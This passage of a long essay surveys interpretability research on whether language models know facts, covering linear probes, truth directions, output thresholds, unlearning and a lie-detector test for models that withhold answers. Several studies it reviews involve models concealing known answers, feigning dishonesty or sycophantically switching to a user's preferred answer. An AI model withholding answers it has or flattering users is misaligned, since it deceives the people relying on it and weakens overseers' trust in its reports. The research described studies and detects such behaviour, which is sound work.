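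The definition compares the probe with the best external score, here 6/6 against 5/6, so the gap is 20% of the external score. If the probability of producing each answer were the only external score tried, the gap would be 200%. That probability also partly reflects how people phrase things, since few people answer "The city of Canberra". Gekhman and colleagues tried adjusting it for answer length, but asking the model to judge each answer worked better in every test.

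### A thousand wrong answers

They applied the definition to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. About 1,700 questions asked who someone had married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. (They left out capital cities, because there are only about 200 of them.)

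For each question, the researchers took the model's preferred answer and sampled 1,000 more according to the model's own probabilities. A different language model judged whether each answer was correct. If the correct answer from their database hadn't come up, the researchers added it. They then scored every answer using three external methods and a linear probe. Using the models' own mistakes as the wrong answers also helps address an objection from Servedio et al. (2025) that studies of truth in hidden states often rely on unrealistic, synthetic statements.

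The probe beat the best external score for all three models on all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a K of 0.7 rather than 0.5. The gap was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. Gekhman and colleagues don't know why the models differ so much, but they suggest that training after pretraining may shift probability towards one answer and away from others that were previously plausible.

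On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers randomly sampled from the model were wrong. In about one in six of these cases, or 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one when the researchers added it to the list. This is very unlikely to be chance. On the questions about spouses, for example, the researchers' counts imply more than 200 different answers per question, so a random ordering would put the correct one first less than once in 200 times.

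Gekhman and colleagues say that the model "perfectly knows" the answer in such cases, and they compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison gives their claim some support, because a person who can't recall an actor's name but immediately picks it out of a list of 200 probably did know it.

But a perfect K requires less than this.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma usually answered "BMW", probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The probe scored both right answers above every wrong one, so K was 1. But the scores were only 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo", and the highest-scoring wrong answer got 0.065. The researchers treat these scores as probabilities that an answer is correct, so the probe rated both right answers as more likely wrong than right. K doesn't reflect this because it measures only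 the order. An internal state that ranks the right answer slightly above the wrong ones, without marking it as true, is much weaker evidence of belief than the comparison with a word on the tip of the tongue suggests.

The practical gain was also modest. The models' preferred answers were right 21.2% of the time. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 random answers raised this to 23.7%, although a perfect chooser would have reached 44.3%. The probe reached 32.0% when the researchers added the missing correct answers to the lists, but doing so requires already having those answers.

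### The model that always answered YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced where correct information disappears between a model's hidden states and its answer. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion followed from some premises. In half the problems it did. In the other half, one change had made the conclusion invalid, usually by negating it. The model answered YES all 1,200 times and so scored exactly 50%.

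The researchers then looked at earlier stages of the computation. At each stage they measured the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion would score higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, where 0.5 is chance:

1. A probe on a middle layer scored 0.964. The problems used 30 argument structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure that it hadn't been trained on.
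2. The model's final scores for the two possible answers, which determine their probabilities, gave 0.887. This figure needs no probe. It uses only the margin, *m* = (score for YES) − (score for NO).
3. The answer itself gave 0.5, because it was always the same.

The model answers YES whenever the margin *m* is above zero. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, but every margin was above zero, so the model answered YES to all of them. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

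Villuri and colleagues therefore changed the threshold, so that the model answered YES only when *m* was above about 2.93. They fitted this number on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Showing the model four worked examples raised accuracy to 81.4% for much the same reason, since it moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and mostly preserved the order of the problems. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, about as high as the probe's 89.8%.

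They conclude that the knowledge is "mis-thresholded", not hidden. The correct verdict is present at every stage they examined and is lost only at the last step, when the software turns the margin into a word.

The margin doesn't capture quite all of the information in a model's internal states, though. The probe did better than the margin by 0.076 in the smallest model and by 0.008 in one with 8 billion weights. On the 82 problems that a model with 4 billion weights got wrong, the probe was right 63% of the time. A threshold can't explain every failure either. When the researchers told that model to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, one version of the prompt almost perfectly reversed its margins, which moving the threshold can't correct.

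Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That is right for their logic problems, but a bad threshold can't have produced the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Gekhman and colleagues' measure, K, depends only on the order of the answers to a question, which stays the same when every answer's score changes by the same amount. The difference may lie in the tasks, since a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, while the name of an obscure person's spouse has to come from the model's weights.

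A bias towards YES could still have inflated the 40% slightly. On the bus question, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same probability of being correct, 0.980. K gives no credit for a tie. When a model answers YES to almost everything, its probabilities cluster near 1, and rounding can create ties between answers whose margins differ. Researchers could check this by recalculating K from the margins.

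### Recognising a withheld answer

Police examiners sometimes use the Concealed Information Test. They show a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys, such as the stolen watch among other watches, and measure whether the suspect's body responds more strongly to the true detail. A suspect who recognises the watch may react to it without admitting anything. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapted this test for models that withhold answers.

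The test uses multiple-choice questions and works as follows:

1. Choose some questions that the model answers correctly under ordinary conditions, and record the hidden state at the last token of each option.
2. For each question, subtract the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one.
3. Average these differences over all the questions. The result, *w*, is a direction that tends to lead from wrong options to right ones.
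4. On a new question, compute the product *x* · *w* for each option's hidden state *x*. The option with the highest product is the one that the model "recognises".

Dingeto tried this test on eight models from five families while they withheld answers. It identified the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it did so only 28% to 40% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So the test doesn't simply pick out options that would look correct to anyone.

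Dingeto then applied the test after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove what a model knows about a subject. In Gemma-2-9B, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions the model could never answer. When the training targeted a single subject, recognition fell most in that subject, to 34%, and less in two related subjects, from 91% to 68% and from 76% to 51%. A model gives a wrong answer whether it is withholding the right one or has unlearned it, but the test usually distinguished the two cases.

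A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. It doesn't show whether the model lost a fact or never had it. A little retraining can sometimes bring unlearned facts back, as Dingeto acknowledges, so unlearning may leave traces of a fact in the weights that the test misses. A model trained to evade the test can also defeat it.

Dingeto's models withheld answers that they gave correctly under ordinary conditions, so someone who grounds knowledge in dispositions can also say that the models knew them. The test is useful when an observer sees only the conditions in which a model withholds answers. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, asked their models to do their best to find the correct answer, and on many questions 1,000 attempts didn't produce it. Any evidence that the models knew those answers has to come from their hidden states.

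The information may also disappear at different stages. In Gemma-2-9B, recognition peaked at layer 24 of 43 and in the last layers fell back towards the level for unknown questions. The verdict on the logic problems, however, was still largely present in the final output scores.

### The choice of comparison

The amount of knowledge that appears hidden depends heavily on what researchers compare the probe with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from fifty labelled questions, much as Dingeto did, and tested it on five models with 1 to 8 billion weights. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, choosing the answer furthest along this direction was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer whose words the model assigned the highest probability. They concluded that hidden states contain more information about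 correctness than models use in their answers.

The result depended on the kind of question, however. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction from the science questions to choose sensible completions for sentences, three models scored 11 to 27 percentage points lower than when they picked the most probable completion. The direction also didn't help to choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions, where accuracy was 35.3%, against 36.0% for the model's preferred answers. So the direction isn't a general mark of correct answers.

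The main comparison was also weak because it measured the direction against the length-adjusted probability of each answer's words. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, that score did worse than asking the model to judge each answer. A weak external score can make hidden knowledge look much larger than it is, as the invented Canberra scores illustrate.

In studies of a related task, detecting a model's errors, hidden states lose much of their advantage under stronger comparisons. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence of a model's output removed an average of 60% of the probes' signal across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to a combination of output-based measures improved the detection of wrong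 multiple-choice answers by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. The gains were below 0.005 on a second task, where the output-based measures were already nearly perfect.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise. The paper suggests that this is because correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model "need not represent". If two models with the same weights were in different worlds, one could be right and the other wrong even though their hidden states were identical. But a model could represent how well supported an answer is, and in most ordinary cases this would help to predict whether the answer is correct.

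### What the labels might supply

A probe has an advantage over the model's own answers because people train it on examples marked right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while their external scores used no labels. A critic can therefore argue that the labels supply part of what the probe appears to find in the model. A defender can reply that a linear probe only weights and adds the numbers it receives, so if it succeeds on facts that weren't in its training data, the information must have been in the hidden states.

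The defender is right that the information must be there in some form, but as with Othello-GPT's list of moves, a probe can learn to compute something that the model never does. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text answers did. Suppose the hidden states for a county encode its average income and its share of graduates, and the labels show that unemployment tends to fall as both rise. The linear model could then estimate the county's unemployment quite well even if the language model had no representation of it.

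The study partly answers this worry with a version that uses labels only for statistics other than the one it estimates. That version still beat the text answers. But a combination learned from labels for one statistic can also work for another, for example if it distinguishes rich counties from poor ones. The language model would then be like a person who has all the premises of an argument but has never drawn the conclusion.

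To separate what the model contributes from what the labels contribute, researchers need controls for each thing that the labels could teach.

There is good evidence that the probe didn't just memorise facts from its training data. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and products in the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained classifiers on the text of the questions and answers alone, without the model's later layers. These classifiers got at least 95% of the training examples right but only 49% to 51% of new ones, where chance was 50%. The probe got 64% of the new ones right. The researchers ran this check on only one model.

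A probe can also learn what correct answers tend to look like. Villuri and colleagues tested for this by removing the premises from their logic problems, so that nobody could tell whether a conclusion followed. The probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so much of its success didn't depend on the logic. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones in different roles, removing the premises lowered the score much more, from 0.915 to 0.592. In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions, and ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as hidden states or better.

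Their most careful test removes such cues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model is asked whether a given position is where it ends up. Every wrong position is the right answer to a different problem, so a position alone can't reveal whether it is correct. A probe given only the positions scored 0.500. On long paths, the full probe scored 0.58 and the output margin 0.54, both close to chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, which is fairly good evidence that the model computes information its output doesn't fully show.

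The study of 1,000 wrong answers would benefit from the same design. Gekhman and colleagues took the correct answers they added from a database, while the wrong answers were the model's own samples. Some of those samples may have been invented names. Hidden states carry information about whether a name is familiar, as the experiments on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed. A probe that gave familiar names higher scores might therefore have favoured the added answers, and classifiers trained on text alone wouldn't reveal this. Researchers could rule it out by using the correct answer to each question as a wrong answer to another.

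Differences between the sources of the examples can mislead in the same way. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a probe that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in Llama 3.1 8B with 97.4% accuracy, although the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. But the answerable questions came from existing quiz collections, and the dataset's creators compiled the unanswerable ones separately, so the probe may have learned to tell the two collections apart. The post acknowledges that the probe might be detecting something like plausibility. According to the post's figures, the model also declined 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the unanswerable ones, so there is little evidence that its refusals depended on whatever the probe detected.

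A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly could do so by learning which questions are hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes on the hidden states of one model to predict whether a different model would be right. These probes did about as well as probes on the second model's own hidden states, partly because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time on factual ones. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. So models seem to carry some information about their own memory that other models lack, but much less than a probe's raw accuracy suggests.

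This control tests whether only one model has the information, which knowledge doesn't require. If Llama's and Gemma's hidden states both favour the right answer to a question, both models may still know it, just as two people can know the same thing. K also isn't confounded by question difficulty, because it compares different answers to the same question.

A fair comparison would let methods that use only the model's outputs draw on the labels too. Villuri and colleagues did this by fitting the threshold on labelled problems, which recovered most of what their probe had found. Researchers could also put labelled examples in the prompt, or train a small classifier on several external scores. If the gap between the probe and these methods then closes, the probe's advantage came from the labels rather than its access to hidden states.

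Researchers can also give the probe fewer labels. Dingeto found that ten questions were enough for 82% recognition in Gemma-2-9B, and that using up to 160 barely changed the result. A method that used labels only to choose among a few candidate directions reached 81.2% on one benchmark, compared with 82.5% for the version that used labels throughout. Ten examples can't teach a probe the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, but they could teach it a simple pattern in the wording, so the text-only control is still needed. When Dingeto had the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, a text-only method identified the withheld answer 68% of the time, nearly as often as a method that used the hidden states (74%).

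The most direct control is to change what the model has learned and keep the labels the same. Researchers could train a probe on each of the two small models imagined earlier, which learn different capitals for Australia, using the same labelled questions about other countries. If the probes favour Canberra in one model and Sydney in the other, the answer comes from the models, but if both favour Canberra, it comes from somewhere else. Dingeto's unlearning experiment is close to this, since it changed the model and kept the questions the same. The fall in recognition from 85% to 39% would be hard to explain if the labels or the wording of the options had supplied the answers.

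## What do probes for knowledge actually detect?

If recognition falls after unlearning, then a probe's success depends on something the model has learned, though that may not be knowledge. A probe that picks out "Canberra" could be responding to whether the answer is true, to how often the word appears near "Australia", or to how easy the question is.

Neither Kornblith's account nor Nagel's requires knowledge to have an internal signature, but if knowledge has one, probes should be able to find it. A probe trained on capital cities should then work on arithmetic too. It should respond to known facts but not to lucky guesses or confident errors, and its readings should depend on what the model has learned, not only on the question. Most of the scores below are again the probability that a probe ranks a true item above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranks every pair the wrong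 way round.

### One truth direction or many?

A linear probe picks out a direction in the space of hidden states and scores each statement by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions that separated true statements from false ones and also worked on new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. After training on number comparisons, the wording classifier scored 0.49 on statements about what Spanish words mean in English, while the probes, on models with 13 and 70 billion weights, both scored 0.97. Nothing in the wording of number comparisons helps with Spanish, so this is strong evidence that the hidden states for the two subjects have something in common.

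The same method did much worse when trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, which looks like an easier step. The wording classifier scored 0.00, the probe on the smaller model 0.07, and the probe on the larger one 0.55. A classifier can learn from "larger than" statements that a statement is true when the bigger number comes first, and that rule gives the wrong answer for every "smaller than" statement. The probe on the smaller model seems to have learned a very similar rule.

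Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found a related failure in 2024, when classifiers trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure to particular layers. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same form. But at layers 4 to 10 they scored close to 0 on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", classifying the true ones as false and the false ones as true. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

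A model of hidden states that Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 explains how a probe can get negations exactly backwards. It treats the hidden state of a statement roughly as

h = average + τ**g** + τp**q**,

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and **g** and **q** are two directions. The product τp is +1 whenever the city is in the country named, whether or not the sentence contains "not". So **g** tracks truth, while **q** tracks whether the city and the country belong together. In plain statements these always agree, and a probe trained only on plain statements learns the sum **g** + **q**. If the two directions are at right angles, its reading differs from the average by

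- τ(|**g**|² + |**q**|²) on plain statements, and
- τ(|**g**|² − |**q**|²) on negated ones.

The second expression has the wrong sign whenever **q** is longer than **g**. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7, **q** accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the hidden states and **g** for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers **g** accounted for the larger share. So this model did have a general truth direction, and the earlier failures came from probing the wrong layer or training on only one kind of sentence.

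Their other results are mixed. A probe trained on simple sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 averaged 0.96 on statements about cities, which is hard to explain if a model represents truth separately for each subject. But a probe trained on whether exactly two out of two listed cities were in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also changed the probes' directions almost completely. On sums with three operations, even a probe trained on such sums scored only 0.59 with one of the prompts. This last result may not count against a general signal, because a small model might not have worked out the answers, and the study didn't check whether it could.

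All these probes classify statements that researchers wrote. Predicting whether a model's own answer is right is a different task, and the evidence for a single signal is weaker there. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes for this task on four Mistral and Llama models, using ten sets of questions and tasks. The probes did best on the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one Mistral model on trivia questions, they scored 0.85 on those tokens and 0.76 at the end of the question. The probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, but they did no better than measures of the model's output uncertainty when the tasks needed different skills, such as recalling facts and judging whether a film review is favourable. Orgad and colleagues concluded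 that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth".

Probes can fail to transfer even between sets of factual questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* moved probes between three such sets without retraining them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe kept 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, but in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B the transfer collapsed. The Llama model also had a much stronger signal before transfer. On one set of questions about obscure subjects, predictions from its hidden states were 25 percentage points better than predictions from features of the prompt, compared with 4 for Qwen. The paper notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse questions they had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on the other two models describe no such step. If that training explains the difference,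 a general signal of correctness may come from how developers train a model rather than from the knowledge itself.

### When two directions look different

Researchers often compare probes by the angle between their directions. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, found that the directions for correct answers to science questions, school subjects and questions about common misconceptions were nearly at right angles in two small models. They took this to mean that a model has several independent notions of a correct answer. (The paper now has a more cautious title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.)

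The angle can be misleading because hidden states vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight each direction by how much the hidden states actually vary along it. For two probes a and b, their measure is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Take an invented case with only two dimensions, in which the hidden states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along the other. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary similarity of −0.92. But the axis on which they disagree hardly varies, so they rate almost every statement alike, and their weighted similarity is 0.995. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes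 transferred, against 56% for the ordinary angle. Near-right angles are therefore poor evidence of separate signals unless the transfer fails too.

Ying and colleagues tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, and as a matter of ethics. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the other four. This is some of the best evidence for a general direction, but that direction is an odd marker of knowledge because it also covers fiction. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is correct within the story but describes nothing that happened. A direction that groups it with "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" tracks what is correct to say on a subject, which is close to truth but not the same.

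The probes scored only about 0.55 on two further sets. In one, the model had dropped its original answer for one the user preferred. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. But a probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one subject can miss the general one.

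Ying and colleagues are right that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, as the case of negation shows. Successful joint training is weaker evidence for such a direction than transfer to subjects left out of the training. Suppose a model marked truths about cities along a direction **a** and truths about numbers along a direction **b** at right angles to it. A probe along **a** + **b** would then work on both subjects, and Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a sum like this. They also cite a 2024 study in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer to other tasks, which is better evidence. In the pretend-dishonest set, true statements are labelled as lies because the prompt had led the user to expect false ones, so a probe that succeeds on both this set and ordinary facts can't be tracking truth alone.

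A general truth direction can survive further training. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that a single direction, fitted once on Qwen3-32B, scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements in 15 adapted versions of the model. But training can change how well a direction generalises. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.62 in the chat version.

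Together, the recent studies make it fairly likely that larger models have a direction that separates simple true statements from simple false ones across many subjects. They give much less reason to think that a single direction shows whether a model's own answers are right.

### Recalling a fact and recalling an error

Even a signal that works in every subject might mark something other than truth. A model asked for Barack Obama's birthplace may answer "Chicago", where he made his career, instead of "Honolulu". This error isn't a guess made in ignorance, since it draws on a real association between Obama and Chicago. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked whether such errors look different from correct answers inside a model. (Their own example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago. He taught there but studied elsewhere,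 so people make errors of association too.)

The researchers took 12,293 facts from the database Wikidata, turned each into an unfinished sentence, and had two models complete it. They then ran each sentence again while blocking the model's attention to the subject's name, and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied heavily on the name. They called the other wrong answers unassociated errors. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

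Inside the model, the associated errors closely resembled the correct answers. In both cases, the hidden states for the subject's name were equally strong, and a lot of information passed from the name to the point where the answer begins. By layer 25, the hidden states at that point had spread out for both, with an average similarity of about 0.2 between sentences. For unassociated errors the similarity was about 0.5, as one might expect if those hidden states depended mostly on the form of the sentence.

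Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to distinguish correct answers from each kind of error. They scored as follows:

| What the detector used | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
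| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The detectors mostly responded to whether the model was recalling something, and only weakly to whether what it recalled was true. The methods in the last two rows don't use hidden states, yet they do nearly as well on unassociated errors. So a probe can get a high overall score on this task without detecting anything about truth.

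Refusal training showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that sort. It refused only 28% of the questions on which it made associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training it directly on associated errors raised its refusal rate on such questions only to 33%.

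This matters because knowledge is factive. The argument about two models with the same weights showed that no probe can separate knowledge from false belief in every possible case, but it relied on a very remote possible world. Here a single model in the actual world produces true and false answers by what looks like the same process, and probes have trouble telling the true answers from the false ones. At best, probes have detected a belief-like state that a model can be in whether or not its answer is true.

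Detecting recall is still useful. Suppose a probe screened out every unassociated error but couldn't tell which of the remaining answers were correct. By the counts for Llama, the share of correct answers would rise from 29% to 71%. A follower of Kornblith might therefore say the probe had found a fairly reliable process, although most people would want a process to be right more than 71% of the time before calling its outputs knowledge.

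Unassociated errors were also much rarer for well-known subjects. In the bottom third of the popularity range, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so probes would miss nearly three in ten errors. A user who asks mostly about famous people would get less protection from such a probe than its overall score suggests.

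Some of the resemblance is to be expected, because the researchers selected associated errors by their reliance on the name. This guaranteed strong attention to the name, as they acknowledge. Their measurements of the hidden states depend less on this selection. The detectors may also have missed part of the signal. The one that used the last token read it only at the last layer, while Orgad and colleagues found stronger signals at the answer's own tokens, in middle to later layers. A score of 0.69 is better than chance, so the hidden states probably carry a little information that separates true recall from false.

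The study also counted every correct answer as a recalled fact, without checking whether the model had guessed it. Blocking attention to "Astrid Lindgren" removes the Swedish surname as well as the person, so a large change in the probabilities might mean only that the model had been guessing from the name. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a lucky guess looks like recall.

The choice of false statements also affects what a probe can learn. If researchers make falsehoods by pairing cities with random countries, a probe can succeed by detecting that Paris has little to do with Australia. This would work less well for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", where the two names are closely associated. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built two more realistic kinds of test. One used plausible true and false sentences drawn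 from tables, and the other used statements based on models' own answers to quiz questions. In the two open models they studied, earlier findings only partly held up, and probes still generalised poorly to the statements based on models' answers.

### The model or the question?

A probe could also predict correct answers without responding to anything specific to the model. Ashuach and colleagues say a hidden state contains a public part, which any model could get from reading the question, and a private part, such as whether this model has just retrieved a memory. They compared probes on a model's own hidden states with probes on another model's to try to separate the two parts.

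On complete sets of factual questions, Gemma-2-9B's own hidden states had a small advantage, while Llama's and Qwen's had none. The advantage of about 5% on factual questions that divided the models is not five percentage points. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

share closed = (own score − best other score) / (1 − best other score).

For Gemma on one set of trivia questions, an improvement of 0.034 closed 6.8% of this distance. That implies that on the questions where the models disagreed, the probe scored about 0.53 using Gemma's own hidden states and 0.50, or chance, using the other model's. On all the questions in the set, the scores were about 0.75 and 0.73. So most of what the probe used to predict Gemma's answers didn't help when the models disagreed.

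These scores average over layers. At the best layer, Gemma's advantage on the same questions was larger, at 0.081. Across the three models, the advantage first appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew from there, which fits the idea that a model retrieves a fact as it processes the question. Questions that divide models of similar ability are also likely to be ones where each model is unsure, so we should expect low scores on them. So for facts, though not for mathematics, there seems to be a private signal, but it is small compared with the public one.

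Logic problems are an extreme example of a public signal. In the experiment where Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every problem, a probe on its hidden states scored 0.964. Villuri and colleagues gave the same problems to a larger model, Phi-3.5, and a probe on Phi-3.5's hidden states scored 0.990. A probe can recover the correct answer from any model that works it out, so a probe on Phi-3.5 would give the same reading whether or not Qwen had understood anything. A probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show which model's knowledge it measures.

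Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a model that runs its 48 layers four times on each token. The model reasoned in writing to answer logic questions, and Kirin's probes read the hidden states of the first 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer. In a first experiment, the probe scored 0.758 at predicting whether the answer would be correct, while the model's confidence in its own words scored 0.515.

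That looks like an early sign of knowledge, but the difference shrank when Kirin took account of difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, the model's confidence and six simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it needed, scored 0.681, while the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Combining them raised the score to 0.734, but the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Question difficulty can therefore predict about as much as the hidden states do. Kirin points out that this doesn't measure how much of the probe's signal reflects difficulty.

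Some of the probe's signal came from something other than confidence and facts about the question. Kirin had the model answer each question several times and took pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. The probe rated the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for confidence and facts about the question.

This remaining signal may have more to do with how quickly the model reaches a conclusion than with knowledge. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came earlier in the text than the right one. Where it did, the probe was right 76% of the time, but in the other 52 pairs it was right only 52% of the time. A simple classifier given only the text of the first 48 tokens did as well as the probe. So the probe may have detected that the model was moving quickly to a conclusion, which a careful reader could also have noticed. On school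 mathematics problems, and in a second version of the model, the results were too uncertain to show whether there was any signal within questions.

Probes for what a model *doesn't* know can be misleading in a similar way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B that predicted well, before the reply began, whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. But the probe's direction corresponded to the word "as", because the model nearly always began a refusal with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Pushing the hidden state far enough in this direction made all of 30 wrong answers begin that way, yet only 30% of them became refusals. Pushing it in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers. So the probe had detected how the model was about to begin its reply, and removing that opening seldom revealed a correct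 answer.

### Could knowledge be one kind in many forms?

These results count against a simple version of the view that knowledge is a natural kind, which says that a single internal signal marks everything a model knows. A defender can answer that a kind doesn't need a single internal form. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with different structures, but biologists still group these eyes together because of what they do. Similarly, a model's knowledge of cities and its knowledge of numbers could take different forms and still belong to one kind.

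This defence is stronger for language models than it first appears, because a system can know something without marking it as true. The small network that learned clock arithmetic can add correctly without a further state marking its answers as correct. Similarly, a model might know that Canberra is the capital of Australia just by having a state with that content that guides its answers. A probe for a general mark of truth, or for whether the model will answer correctly, tests for something more, closer to knowing that one knows. When such a probe fails to transfer, that is evidence against a shared mark, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the facts.

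But a kind must support predictions, and it may not if its forms differ too much. People treated jade as one substance until chemists found that it was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and measurements of one are a poor guide to the other. If knowledge in language models is like jade, then success in detecting knowledge of capitals gives no reason to trust the same method on biology. Defending knowledge as a kind requires finding properties that occur together whatever form the knowledge takes. For example, states that persisted through training because they were accurate might all survive rewording and resist misleading prompts, in geography and arithmetic alike. The studies of truth directions don't test this, since they measure whether one signal transfers, not whether these properties occur together.

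The defender also needs states that guide behaviour, as both Kornblith and Nagel require, and the signals that work across the most subjects have done poorly in tests of this. Ying and colleagues pushed Llama-8B's hidden states along several truth directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specialised directions increased the odds of the right answer over a wrong one, by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction may have included some variation connected with sycophancy. But Kirin also failed to improve answers by steering along a probe's direction, and the study of refusals found no direction that made Qwen more accurate. The attention heads that Pandey switched off did affect whether models agreed with false claims, so some signals of error guide behaviour, but the most general ones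 have not yet been shown to do so.

Allowing knowledge to take many forms doesn't help with associated errors, where a single form covers both knowledge and error. The model may recall "Honolulu" and "Chicago" in the same way, each through an association with Obama. Someone who thinks knowledge is a kind can accept this and say that the associations differ in what sustains them. Training text links Obama's birth to Honolulu because he was born there, but it links him to Chicago because of what he did later, and would do so wherever he had been born.

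## What evidence should a claim that a model knows rest on?

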